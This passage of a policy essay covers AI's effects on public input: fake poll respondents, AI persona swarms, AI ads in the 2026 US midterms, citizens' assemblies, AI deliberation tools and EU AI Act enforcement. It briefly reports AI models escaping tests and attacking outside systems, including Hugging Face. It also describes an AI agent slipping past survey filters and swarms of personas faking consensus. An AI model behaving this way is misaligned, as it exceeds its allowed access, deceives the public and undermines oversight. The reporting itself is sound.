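One agent got past the filters. Its designer knew every test in advance, and the agent passed all four that it attempted. But it needed 22.5 minutes, against 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody could make money this way. This is less reassuring about politics than about ordinary fraud, because someone who wants to shift a poll's results does not need to make a profit. At $6.23 each, 52 fake respondents would cost about $324. The harder part would be getting 52 accounts onto the panel, having the pollster select them, and learning the tests beforehand.

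The danger is therefore mostly to cheap polls. Westwood thinks polls that contact random telephone numbers or addresses are probably immune, and *Public opinion trends in American society* argues that bogus respondents become virtually nonexistent in face-to-face surveys. But such surveys are expensive, so on obscure subjects there may be only one or two polls, both online. A few dozen fake respondents would hardly matter in a presidential race that dozens of firms are polling, but they could matter more in the year's only poll on chip export controls.

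### Crowds that may not exist

Officials and campaigns also judge the public mood from social media, increasingly with software. EyesOver, a program that scans millions of social media sites a day for trends in opinion, is growing in popularity, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Such programs can mislead their users if many of the accounts they scan are bots.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect such accounts to become much harder to recognise. People could spot older bots because they mostly repeated the same message. One operator would instead run thousands of AI personas, each with its own name and history, that join different communities, pick up the local way of talking and adjust to replies in real time. People would then hear the same opinion from what looked like many unconnected strangers, an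 effect Schroeder and colleagues call "synthetic consensus" (quoted by Newton in The Debrief).

Their article appeared in *Science* as a Policy Forum piece, a format for arguments about policy, and much of it is a forecast. Some components of what it forecasts already exist. In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a Russian operation that ran 968 accounts on X and used AI to invent its personas. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments in a Reddit debating forum. One account claimed to be a rape survivor, and the forum's users learned of the experiment only afterwards.

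Neither case involved thousands of agents coordinating themselves across communities, and neither showed that the accounts changed public opinion or a government's policy. A well-run swarm of such agents would be hard to detect, so the lack of a confirmed one is only weak evidence that none exists, and it is not evidence that they are common.

The small effect of hidden persuasion in the basic-income trial gives some reason to doubt that swarms would change many people's minds. But swarms could mislead a government about public opinion without changing any voter's mind, for example if a minister's staff mistook 5,000 personas for voters.

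### The 2026 midterms

Elections are the most important way a government hears from the public, and in 2026 American campaigns used AI on a large scale for the first time. By one count, they spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads.

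The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, published counts of AI-made ads during the campaign. In May it knew of 33 ads with about $20 million behind them. By early September it had found 164 ads with just under $80 million behind them, according to its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). The count reached 220 ads and more than $137 million by October 11, with 88% of the money coming from Republican campaigns and committees, as Rogelberg reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

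These sums cover the cost of showing any ad made partly with AI, even if the AI only supplied a stock shot of a handshake. They are small compared with the $10.8 billion that the tracking firm AdImpact had forecast for all political advertising in the cycle. However, the project says its totals are too low because it often cannot tell whether an ad used AI.

More than 70% of the ads in the October count had no disclaimer saying they used AI. The true share is probably higher, because the project finds some ads by searching for these disclaimers and is more likely to miss ads without them.

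Some of the ads showed opponents saying things they never said. James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, was a frequent target. His opponent, Ken Paxton, ran an ad in which an AI-generated Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered an invented monologue on God and gender. Another ad, from the conservative group Citizens for Sanity, showed an AI-generated Talarico in a dress, singing a parody of a song from *The Sound of Music*. That ad drew millions of views, according to *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026).

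Republicans told Axios that AI ads are cheaper and easier to make than traditional ones. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, adds that Republican voters view AI more favourably, so their candidates risk less by using it. If cost explains the gap between the parties, the gap may not last, since Democrats face the same prices.

Spending totals do not show whether the ads changed any votes. Conventional ads have little effect on average. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 of them on about 34,000 people and found that an ad moved opinions of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A convincing fake might have more effect than an ordinary attack ad, or less if viewers recognise and resent it. Ridout worries more about voters who decide that they can believe nothing, and about candidates who spend their time denying things they never said, though these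 are expectations that cannot be tested by counting ads. Winners usually treat victory as approval of their programme, but if fakes led some voters to reject positions that the loser never held, the result is weaker evidence of what those voters want.

### What the defences cost

Disclosure is the most popular remedy for AI-generated political ads. By June 2026, more than 30 American states had laws on AI-generated media in political advertising, most often requiring a label, but there was no federal requirement. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, partly blame this patchwork of laws for missing labels on the ads.

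A national rule would close the gaps, but if it required the same label for a stock shot of a handshake and a fabricated speech, viewers would learn to ignore the label. Ridout also warns that a false claim can influence people even when they know the video is artificial. Bans go further than labels and conflict with free speech, partly because parody is a legitimate form of political argument. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes on free speech grounds.

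For comments on draft rules, knowing who is paying would be more useful. The Southern California board could have weighed the 20,000 emails differently if a rule had required CiviClick to name its client when it delivered them. Instead, the public learned about the company months after the vote. A rule that applied only to firms sending comments in bulk would not affect individual citizens, although a sponsor could evade it by spreading the work over many small accounts.

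Identity checks would block more fake submissions, but they would also keep out some real people. An employee who wants to report that her company's safety tests are a sham may stay silent if she has to give her name. Other people have no suitable documents or do not trust the agency with them. The checks would not stop a real person from submitting a letter written by AI, and they probably should not. A chatbot can help someone who writes poorly or in a second language to make a good point. Checks are even harder for rules that several countries write together. A French resident might have a reasonable objection to a testing standard agreed between the US and the UK, but neither government could check her identity against its electoral roll.

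An agency can learn a lot from a much lighter check, such as asking the people named on 50 randomly chosen comments whether they wrote or approved them. If 10% of all comments are fakes, submitted without the named person's approval, the sample has about a 99.5% chance of including at least one. Many people will ignore the message, so the agency could not estimate the exact share of fakes, but several clear denials would justify a closer look before the vote.

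The most reliable defence is to stop treating the number of comments as a measure of opinion. An agency that wants to know what residents think can survey 1,000 chosen at random, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points if most respond. Mass emails cannot change that result, because the agency chooses whom to ask. The agency can still read the comments for what a survey would miss, such as a plumber's warning that older houses lack the wiring for electric heaters. Software can group 4,000 versions of one argument so that officials consider it once, although someone would need to check that it had not hidden a separate point, like the plumber's, in the group.

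Surveys cost money, and they are worse than letters used to be at showing how much people care. They give the same weight to a resident who has never thought about her water heater as to one who cannot afford to replace hers. Respondents can say how much they care, but saying so takes no effort, whereas writing a letter did.

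## Can citizens steer AI policy, with or without AI's help?

Random surveys protect officials from being misled by fake letters, but on a subject as new as advanced AI, people may form their opinions as they answer. Most people in the democracies pollsters have studied want more rules for AI, but they are much less settled on who should write the rules and what they would give up for them. Some governments have therefore given small groups of citizens time to study the subject, and several research teams think AI could let thousands do the same.

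### What publics say they want

*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports on a survey of 24,493 people in 11 countries, including Germany, Poland, South Korea and the United States. In every country, a majority supported an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Support ranged from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain. The interviews took place in 2024 and 2025, before the debate about slowing frontier AI began in September 2026.

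American polls have had similar results. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of US voters want a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a poll in which 1,007 likely voters had to choose between pairs of policies for advanced AI. Mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative, and having no regulation always lost. The institute favours regulation and chose the options, but pollsters with less at stake have found much the same.

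In 2025, Gallup asked Americans whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. About 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Naming China as the rival does not seem to reverse this preference. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a February 2026 survey of 1,741 registered voters, who consistently preferred rules even if America risked losing its lead.

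People also like the idea of international rules. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025, and about three-quarters expected international laws to cover AI. People agree less on who should lead. In 25 countries that the Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. When Pew asked a similar question in seven middle-income countries in 2026, China came first with a median of 43%, followed by the United States at 35% and the EU at 34%, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). The two surveys covered different sets of countries, so these figures do not show a trend. The 2025 results do suggest that an American-led coalition would start with less public trust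 abroad than a European-led one, at least in the countries surveyed.

### How firm are these opinions?

Two surveys published five days apart in September 2026 show how much the results of polls on AI depend on the question asked. Gallup found that optimism about AI outweighed concern across 37 countries (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*), with positive feelings outnumbering negative ones in 34 of them (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Pew also surveyed 37 countries, but Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, stresses pessimism about jobs and inequality. When Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement, a median of 37% were more concerned and 41% felt both equally. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot but fears for her job could truthfully sound positive to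 Gallup and worried to Pew.

Sacchi and Buzzelli's survey tested this sensitivity directly by describing different effects of AI on employment. Demand for strict workplace rules was highest when AI destroyed jobs without bringing firms any extra profit, and it fell sharply when AI also created jobs. Respondents on the left wanted stricter rules than those on the right, but the scenario mattered more than ideology. This looks more like a reasonable response to different facts than confusion. It also means that a politician who can convince voters that AI will create jobs can change how much regulation they want.

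Trust in a regulator partly reflects opinions about whoever is in power. In Pew's 2025 survey, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the US government to regulate AI effectively, according to IT-Online. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted the United States to do so, compared with 15% of people on the left. A change of president could probably shift these numbers substantially even if American AI policy stayed the same.

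Many people also lack facts needed to answer the questions. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* reports that in June 2026, 33% of Americans were not sure whether their own country or China was more advanced in AI. Voters can want safety tests without knowing this, but they need to know it to judge whether the tests are worth "falling behind China". Stanford HAI reports that 41% of Americans thought federal rules would not go far enough and 27% thought they would go too far, which leaves about a third with no clear view. An earlier Brookings review of 218 opinion studies found that many people held mixed or inconsistent views on AI.

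None of the polls found a majority for leaving AI unregulated, and the preference for rules holds across several wordings. But the polls show only a fairly general preference. Few of the questions mention trade-offs such as higher taxes, lost jobs or delayed medicines, and none would help a minister decide how strict a test for biological danger should be. Support for rules may also be too weak to decide many votes. In a June 2026 survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, described by GZERO Media (2026), just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, a larger share than for immigration.

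### Giving citizens time to think

A citizens' assembly tries to find out what people would want if they had studied a question. Organisers choose a group by lot, usually adjusting it to match the population in age, sex and education. The members hear experts, argue in small groups and write recommendations. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* counts more than 1,000 such exercises worldwide on all subjects, and cites research finding that they can reduce polarisation and build trust.

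There have been few assemblies on AI, and they have tended to come after the main decisions. During the 2023 Bletchley summit, the campaign group Connected by Data ran a People's Panel on AI with 11 members of the public. They asked for a global governing body that would include citizens, but none exists. In early 2024, the Belgian government gathered about 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends to discuss AI in Europe. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel could only advise on what the EU should do next.

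The EU has since held a citizens' panel on a broader subject, democratic resilience. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* announced the panel's end in November 2026. About 150 citizens deliberated for three months and made 23 recommendations on subjects including technology, education and political accountability, according to AiSeek's *Citizens’ panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026). The Commission has promised to use the recommendations in its work on democratic resilience, but it is too early to check whether it will.

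In May 2026, California opened Engaged California, an online consultation programme, to every resident who wanted to discuss AI, rather than selecting participants at random. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the most support: holding AI companies accountable for the harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. One participant wanted the state to make companies "open up their black box".

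The governor's office expects these recommendations to "help guide policy decisions" but has not named a law that came from them. California's main frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect four months before the consultation opened. The participants volunteered, so they may not be typical of Californians.

The campaign Citizens' Track on AI, for which Connected by Data is the interim secretariat, wants global citizen deliberation to be central to international AI governance and has sent the United Nations practical recommendations. Yale political theorist Landemore (2026) goes further in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposing a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity, be independent of frontier developers and national governments, and help set the pace of development.

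That independence would protect the assembly from lobbying by ministers, and choosing members by lot would make them hard to buy in advance. But independence would also mean that nobody had to obey the assembly. If governments agreed to obey it, the arrangement would fail two of the four tests unless national parliaments had approved the assembly's powers and could revoke them, because voters cannot remove members chosen by lot. An assembly that advised negotiators, who had to respond publicly to its advice, would avoid this problem and still give voters a way to judge the result.

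### A machine for finding common ground

Assemblies are small because they are expensive. Ten thousand people in groups of ten would need a thousand facilitators, and someone would have to read everything the participants wrote. The best-known attempt to automate part of this work is the "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that political decisions gain legitimacy from reasoned discussion.

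The system works as follows:

1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts several statements that might express the group's common view.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions to pick the most promising ones.
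4. The members rank these drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the members vote again.

More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. In one of them, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time. Agreement among members on the question also rose by about 8 percentage points on average. The revised statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms rather than simply repeating the majority's opinion. Tessler's team then repeated the exercise with about 200 people chosen to represent the British population and got broadly similar results.

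The 56% figure is a modest win over human mediators who were ordinary participants, and a professional mediator might have done better than the AI. The participants never talked to one another, and the system did not check their facts. The experiment therefore shows that AI can draft a statement that five strangers will accept. That is useful, but drafting a statement is only the last stage of an assembly's work.

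In *Position*, a machine-learning conference paper, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) make the general case for using AI in larger deliberations. They think AI could do three jobs with few extra resources for each added participant: prompting people to reflect before they post, grouping and summarising thousands of contributions, and keeping discussions civil. They want AI to reduce the effort of finding information but not the effort of thinking about it, because people change their minds partly by working through other views. They also acknowledge that minority opinions are often under-represented in both the text used to train models and the summaries models write.

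### Sending an agent instead

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that interviews a person and then debates on that person's behalf. The researchers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, recruited 746 Americans to divide a budget among four priorities on an AI safety topic. For privacy, for example, one priority was limiting government surveillance. Each participant tried three methods, in random order and on different topics.

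| Method | Who argued for the participant | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The participant, in a debate with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| AI representative | An agent that had interviewed the participant | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Nobody; one model interviewed the participant and wrote the policy | 6.1 |

On these ratings, the representative closed just over half of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion. It closed 68% of the gap on a longer satisfaction questionnaire and 82% on a measure of fairness. But "direct discussion" meant arguing with four AIs, which one participant found hard to keep up with. The study did not compare AI representatives with a conversation among people. Participants split evenly when the researchers asked them to imagine that comparison.

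The more worrying results come from 5,947 debates between agents that represented simulated people. An agent pulled the final budget closer to its person's wishes if the person told it to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and less if they ran on Mistral Large. A citizen could thus lose influence because she told her agent to cooperate, or because of the model it ran on. Anthis and colleagues suggest limits on speaking, which would help with message length but not with differences between models.

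In an earlier set of 1,000 debates, agents drafted rules for swarms of AI agents, and every debate ended at the first opportunity because the debaters already agreed. People with conflicting interests seldom agree so quickly. The researchers switched to budgets because spending more on one priority means spending less on another, so agreeable wording could not hide disagreement.

Anthis and colleagues also suggest that agents could deliberate on information that companies and governments cannot show the public. This would be attractive for joint AI testing, where some questions have to stay secret. But a citizen who cannot see the evidence cannot tell whether her agent reached the conclusion she would have reached, so she would have to trust the agent much as she now has to trust the testing institute.

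### The case for keeping AI at arm's length

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) raise objections to such tools that go beyond their current quality. They think a procedure for settling conflicts has to be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge, so that the losers have a reason to accept the result. Anyone can check a vote by recounting it, but there is no equivalent check on a language model's judgement that a certain paragraph best expresses the views of 10,000 people, and running the model again might produce a different paragraph.

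They also suspect that people approve machine-written compromises partly because the wording hides their disagreements. For instance, supporters and opponents of strict AI testing could both accept "tests should be robust and proportionate" and still disagree about whether to block a particular model. People in experiments have little to lose by accepting such a sentence, but a developer with a blocked product, or a worker whose job depends on the decision, would read it much more carefully.

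Simulated citizens also raise a problem of consent. Even if a model could predict perfectly how a voter would answer today, she would not have authorised anything, and she would have lost the chance to hear an argument and change her mind. DemocracyNext points out that a synthetic population, a set of simulated people questioned in place of real ones, "learns nothing, listens to no one". An agent that has interviewed a real person is less objectionable, especially if she can read the debate and overrule the agent, but the more often she has to do that, the less time it saves her.

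DemocracyNext is mainly concerned with how AI affects participants. It lists seven abilities that deliberation exercises, from reasoning and dialogue to tolerating conflict, and asks whether people keep them once the AI tool is gone. By that standard, translation and transcription do no harm. An AI-written first summary may be worth some lost practice if participants then question it. But if AI facilitates the discussion or makes sense of the arguments, participants lose the chance to exercise those abilities. No study has yet measured this loss in an assembly, and the evidence that AI weakens reasoning comes mostly from classrooms and offices. Still, it would be odd to run an assembly to involve citizens and then automate their part in it.

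Whoever owns the tools can shape the results, and a frontier AI developer may supply the model that summarises public demands for regulating frontier developers. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), Weinberg finds that public bodies lack the staff, purchasing rules, audit capacity and legal frameworks to supervise these tools. Agencies write vague specifications, suppliers interpret them freely, and officials often waive the right to inspect the software. Weinberg's pessimism about institutions deserves some weight because he supports these methods, and the Carnegie branch where he is a scholar is helping to develop Engaged California.

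Lazar and Manuali conclude that language models should stay "well clear" of formal democratic decisions. They would rather use AI in the informal public sphere, where it could translate, explain policies, moderate discussions and help people find one another's arguments. Reber (2025) reaches a similar view in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, drawing on a French project on civic platforms. He thinks much of the field offers "improved surveys rather than deliberative tools".

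The arm's-length rule seems right for counting votes and choosing between policies. It is harder to apply to summaries, because without AI, an official would often just skim a few hundred of 10,000 comments. Lazar and Manuali accept that AI could eventually summarize well, and officials can check its summaries in the meantime. In Weinberg's hypothetical example, a summary of 10,000 comments on a transport plan leaves out the 200 about one immigrant neighbourhood. A random spot check, which can also expose fake comments, would help. Staff who read 200 randomly chosen comments would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one about that neighbourhood. Returning the draft summary to participants for correction, as Weinberg recommends, would catch other errors.

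### Has any of this changed a law?

The best candidate for an example of citizens steering AI policy is in Taiwan. In March 2024 its digital ministry, then under Audrey Tang, sent text messages to 200,000 phone numbers asking for volunteers to discuss online scams, many of which used AI-generated videos of famous people. It selected about 450 volunteers to reflect the population, and they spent a day in online discussion groups of about ten, managed by software. They favoured making platforms verify who was paying for advertisements and share liability for losses. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law with similar requirements, including a duty to disclose AI-generated likenesses of people in advertisements.

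Tang credits the assembly with shaping the law. The assembly probably influenced some of the content and made the bill harder for platforms to oppose, but Taiwan had already tightened its rules on investment advertisements in 2023 and might have acted anyway. The law also concerns fraud, on which almost everyone outside the industry agrees. Neither an assembly nor an AI-assisted consultation has yet produced a law on how companies train, test or release frontier models. Citizens have hardly ever decided an AI question directly, apart from American local votes on data centres in November 2026.

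Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion suggests that politicians' commitments matter more than technology. In 2016 the Irish parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge, and promised to consider its recommendations. The members met in a hotel, with human facilitators, and recommended lifting the constitutional ban. A parliamentary committee examined the proposal, and in 2018 voters approved the change by 66% to 34%.

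For an agreement on testing frontier models, a parliament could ask a citizens' assembly which risks justify blocking a model, and require ministers to answer the assembly's recommendations in public. The assembly would have to finish before negotiators settled the text, because afterwards the parliament could usually only accept or reject the agreement.

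## How has the European Union done?

The European Union is so far the only case of many democracies making binding AI law together. Its AI Act applies in 27 countries with about 450 million people and, unlike the Council of Europe's convention on AI, did not need each country to ratify it. The EU had decades of practice at making common laws before it turned to AI, so other groups of democracies would probably find the same task harder.

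### How 27 countries made one law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, then have to agree on a text. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and planned to regulate AI mainly by its use. The Act would ban a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour, and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications. General-purpose models, which have many possible uses, did not fit this scheme. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by its research service, notes that the Parliament and the Council added a chapter on these models.

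That chapter nearly failed. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed replacing binding duties for the largest models with codes of conduct. Mistral, a French developer, had lobbied against the duties with the help of Cédric O, a former French digital minister who owned shares in the company. The Parliament insisted on binding rules, and the two sides settled in December after about 36 hours of closed talks.

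Citizens could not read the full text of the AI Act until a journalist leaked it six weeks after negotiators agreed on it. But the Parliament's and the Council's drafts had been public for months, and legislators had more than two years to rewrite the proposal, whereas the Parliament could only accept or reject ACTA. The Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council approved it in May.

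### Which models and which duties

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every developer of such a model must document it for authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

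Developers of the most advanced models have further duties, because the Act treats these models as a "systemic risk", a possible source of large-scale harm. They must assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and help with biological weapons. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models against theft.

The EU's AI Act uses computing power to decide which models pose "systemic risk". The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a model does if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). A common rule of thumb estimates the number of training operations as 6 × parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) × tokens (the pieces of words it trains on). A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴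 operations, just under the threshold. Doubling the parameters would raise the total to 1.8 × 10²⁵, well over the threshold.

Computing power is easier to measure than danger, but it is an imperfect substitute. As algorithms improve, developers can build more capable models without exceeding the computing threshold. The Commission can therefore change the threshold unless the Parliament or the Council objects. It can also apply the same rules to individual models below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in July 2026.

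The Act leaves most of the detail of how developers should meet these duties to a code of practice. Thirteen independent experts, including Bengio, led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 companies, academics and campaigners took part. The Commission published the code in July 2025, three weeks before the duties began. Under its safety chapter, developers should decide in advance how much risk they will accept, use outside evaluators, and report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

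Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No Chinese company was on the first list of signatories in August 2025. Companies that refuse must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

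### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order a company to reduce a risk (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of €1.2 billion.

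The Office has few people for this work. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission asked for 38 more staff, but hiring them depends on the EU's 2027 budget.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, found the Office very cooperative before August and noticeably more demanding afterwards.

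By then the Office faced a difficult case. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had attacked three outside organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In September a Commission spokesman reminded developers that Brussels could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

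Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November it also asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Officially, it was still assessing their replies. EU competition cases often take years, so the lack of a fine after four months is weak evidence of how strict the Office will be.

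The companies have a serious legal defence. Both incidents happened during tests, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not cover models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the EU market. But the Act also requires developers of the most advanced models to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as its sale or use. Stanciuc's report suggests that the Commission may make a similar argument and treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment. If the courts reject that argument, the Act will have little force during development, when a developer knows least about what its model will do.

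Another weakness is that the Office relies on what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three research and campaign groups, two members of the Parliament and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare. They want the EU to be able to check for itself what developers claim about computing power and test results. An Office with 38 safety specialists could probably do that for a few models a year, but not for every new release.

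### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, before most of the Act applied, the Commission proposed to amend it. The proposal became Regulation 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The official reason it gives is that technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance a heavier burden than expected.

The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and published the first of the AI standards only in October 2026. According to 高, only eight member states had told the Commission their contact point for enforcement by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. A company selling hiring software would have had no standard to follow when proving that it complied, and in many countries no regulator to ask.

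The European Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). More than a quarter of the members who took part abstained, compared with 8% on the original Act. The Council approved the Omnibus on 29 June, and the law took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the postponed duties would have begun.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
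|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | August 2026 | unchanged |
| Labels on deepfakes | August 2026 | unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
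| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | none | December 2026 |

The Omnibus weakened a duty already in force, although an unofficial guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, concludes that it rolled back none. Since February 2025 companies had had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support this. The Act also no longer applies directly to machinery, although the Commission can add AI requirements under the machinery rules, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains.

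### Correction or retreat?

Supporters can describe the Omnibus as a legislature correcting a law that was not ready. The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start when it judged the standards ready, by December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The elected bodies made those dates fixed instead, which gave companies certainty and took a decision away from the Commission. They also shortened the grace period for marking AI content and added the ban on sexual images.

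Critics see a retreat under pressure, and the timing partly supports them. In early July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly ruled one out the next day, but proposed a delay four months later. The American government had also lobbied against the code of practice and threatened tariffs over European digital rules.

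The best figures on lobbying come from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence. They added up companies' entries in the EU's lobbying register in October 2025 and found that the technology industry was spending €151 million a year, a third more than in 2023. It employed the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, more than the European Parliament's 720 members. Corporate Europe Observatory had earlier found that 84 of the 97 meetings senior Commission officials held about AI in 2023 were with industry. These figures measure the industry's effort and access, but they cannot show which decisions lobbying changed.

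The Omnibus kept the rules for general-purpose models, which affect American frontier developers most, on schedule. Its delays mainly helped companies that use AI in hiring, lending and machinery, many of them European. European industry therefore seems to have influenced the text more than Washington or the frontier developers did. American pressure could still lead to weak enforcement. But after Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law in 2026, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", and AI Act enforcement still began on schedule.

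Some critics think the EU gave industry too little. Raposo, a law professor, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were mostly cosmetic and that Brussels postponed rules without fixing what she considers overregulation. Her criticism is compatible with the complaint that the EU weakened protection, since postponing a rule does that for now without improving the rule.

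### Labels and elections

The Act is meant to protect public debate mainly by requiring that people be told when they are dealing with AI. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to identify themselves as AI, and anyone who publishes a deepfake in a professional capacity has had to label it. Developers must put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate code on how to do this.

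The exceptions are wide. Soares notes that a chatbot need not identify itself when it is "obvious" that it is AI, that obviously satirical or artistic deepfakes face lighter rules, and that private individuals are exempt. A parody can lose its context when someone reposts it. That matters for content like the Talarico song, which many Americans could have come across without knowing who made it.

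The labelling duties are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on European debate, but experiments suggest that labels may not make AI-written messages less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written policy messages that were labelled as written by AI, labelled as written by a human expert, or left unlabelled. The messages moved opinion by almost 10 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although most participants believed them. A label may still help someone who would otherwise mistake a fabricated video for a real event.

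AI systems meant to influence an election or people's votes count as high-risk under the Act, so their makers will have to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. But the Omnibus postponed these duties, along with the rest, to December 2027. That is after France elects a president in April 2027 and after Poland is due to elect a parliament that autumn.

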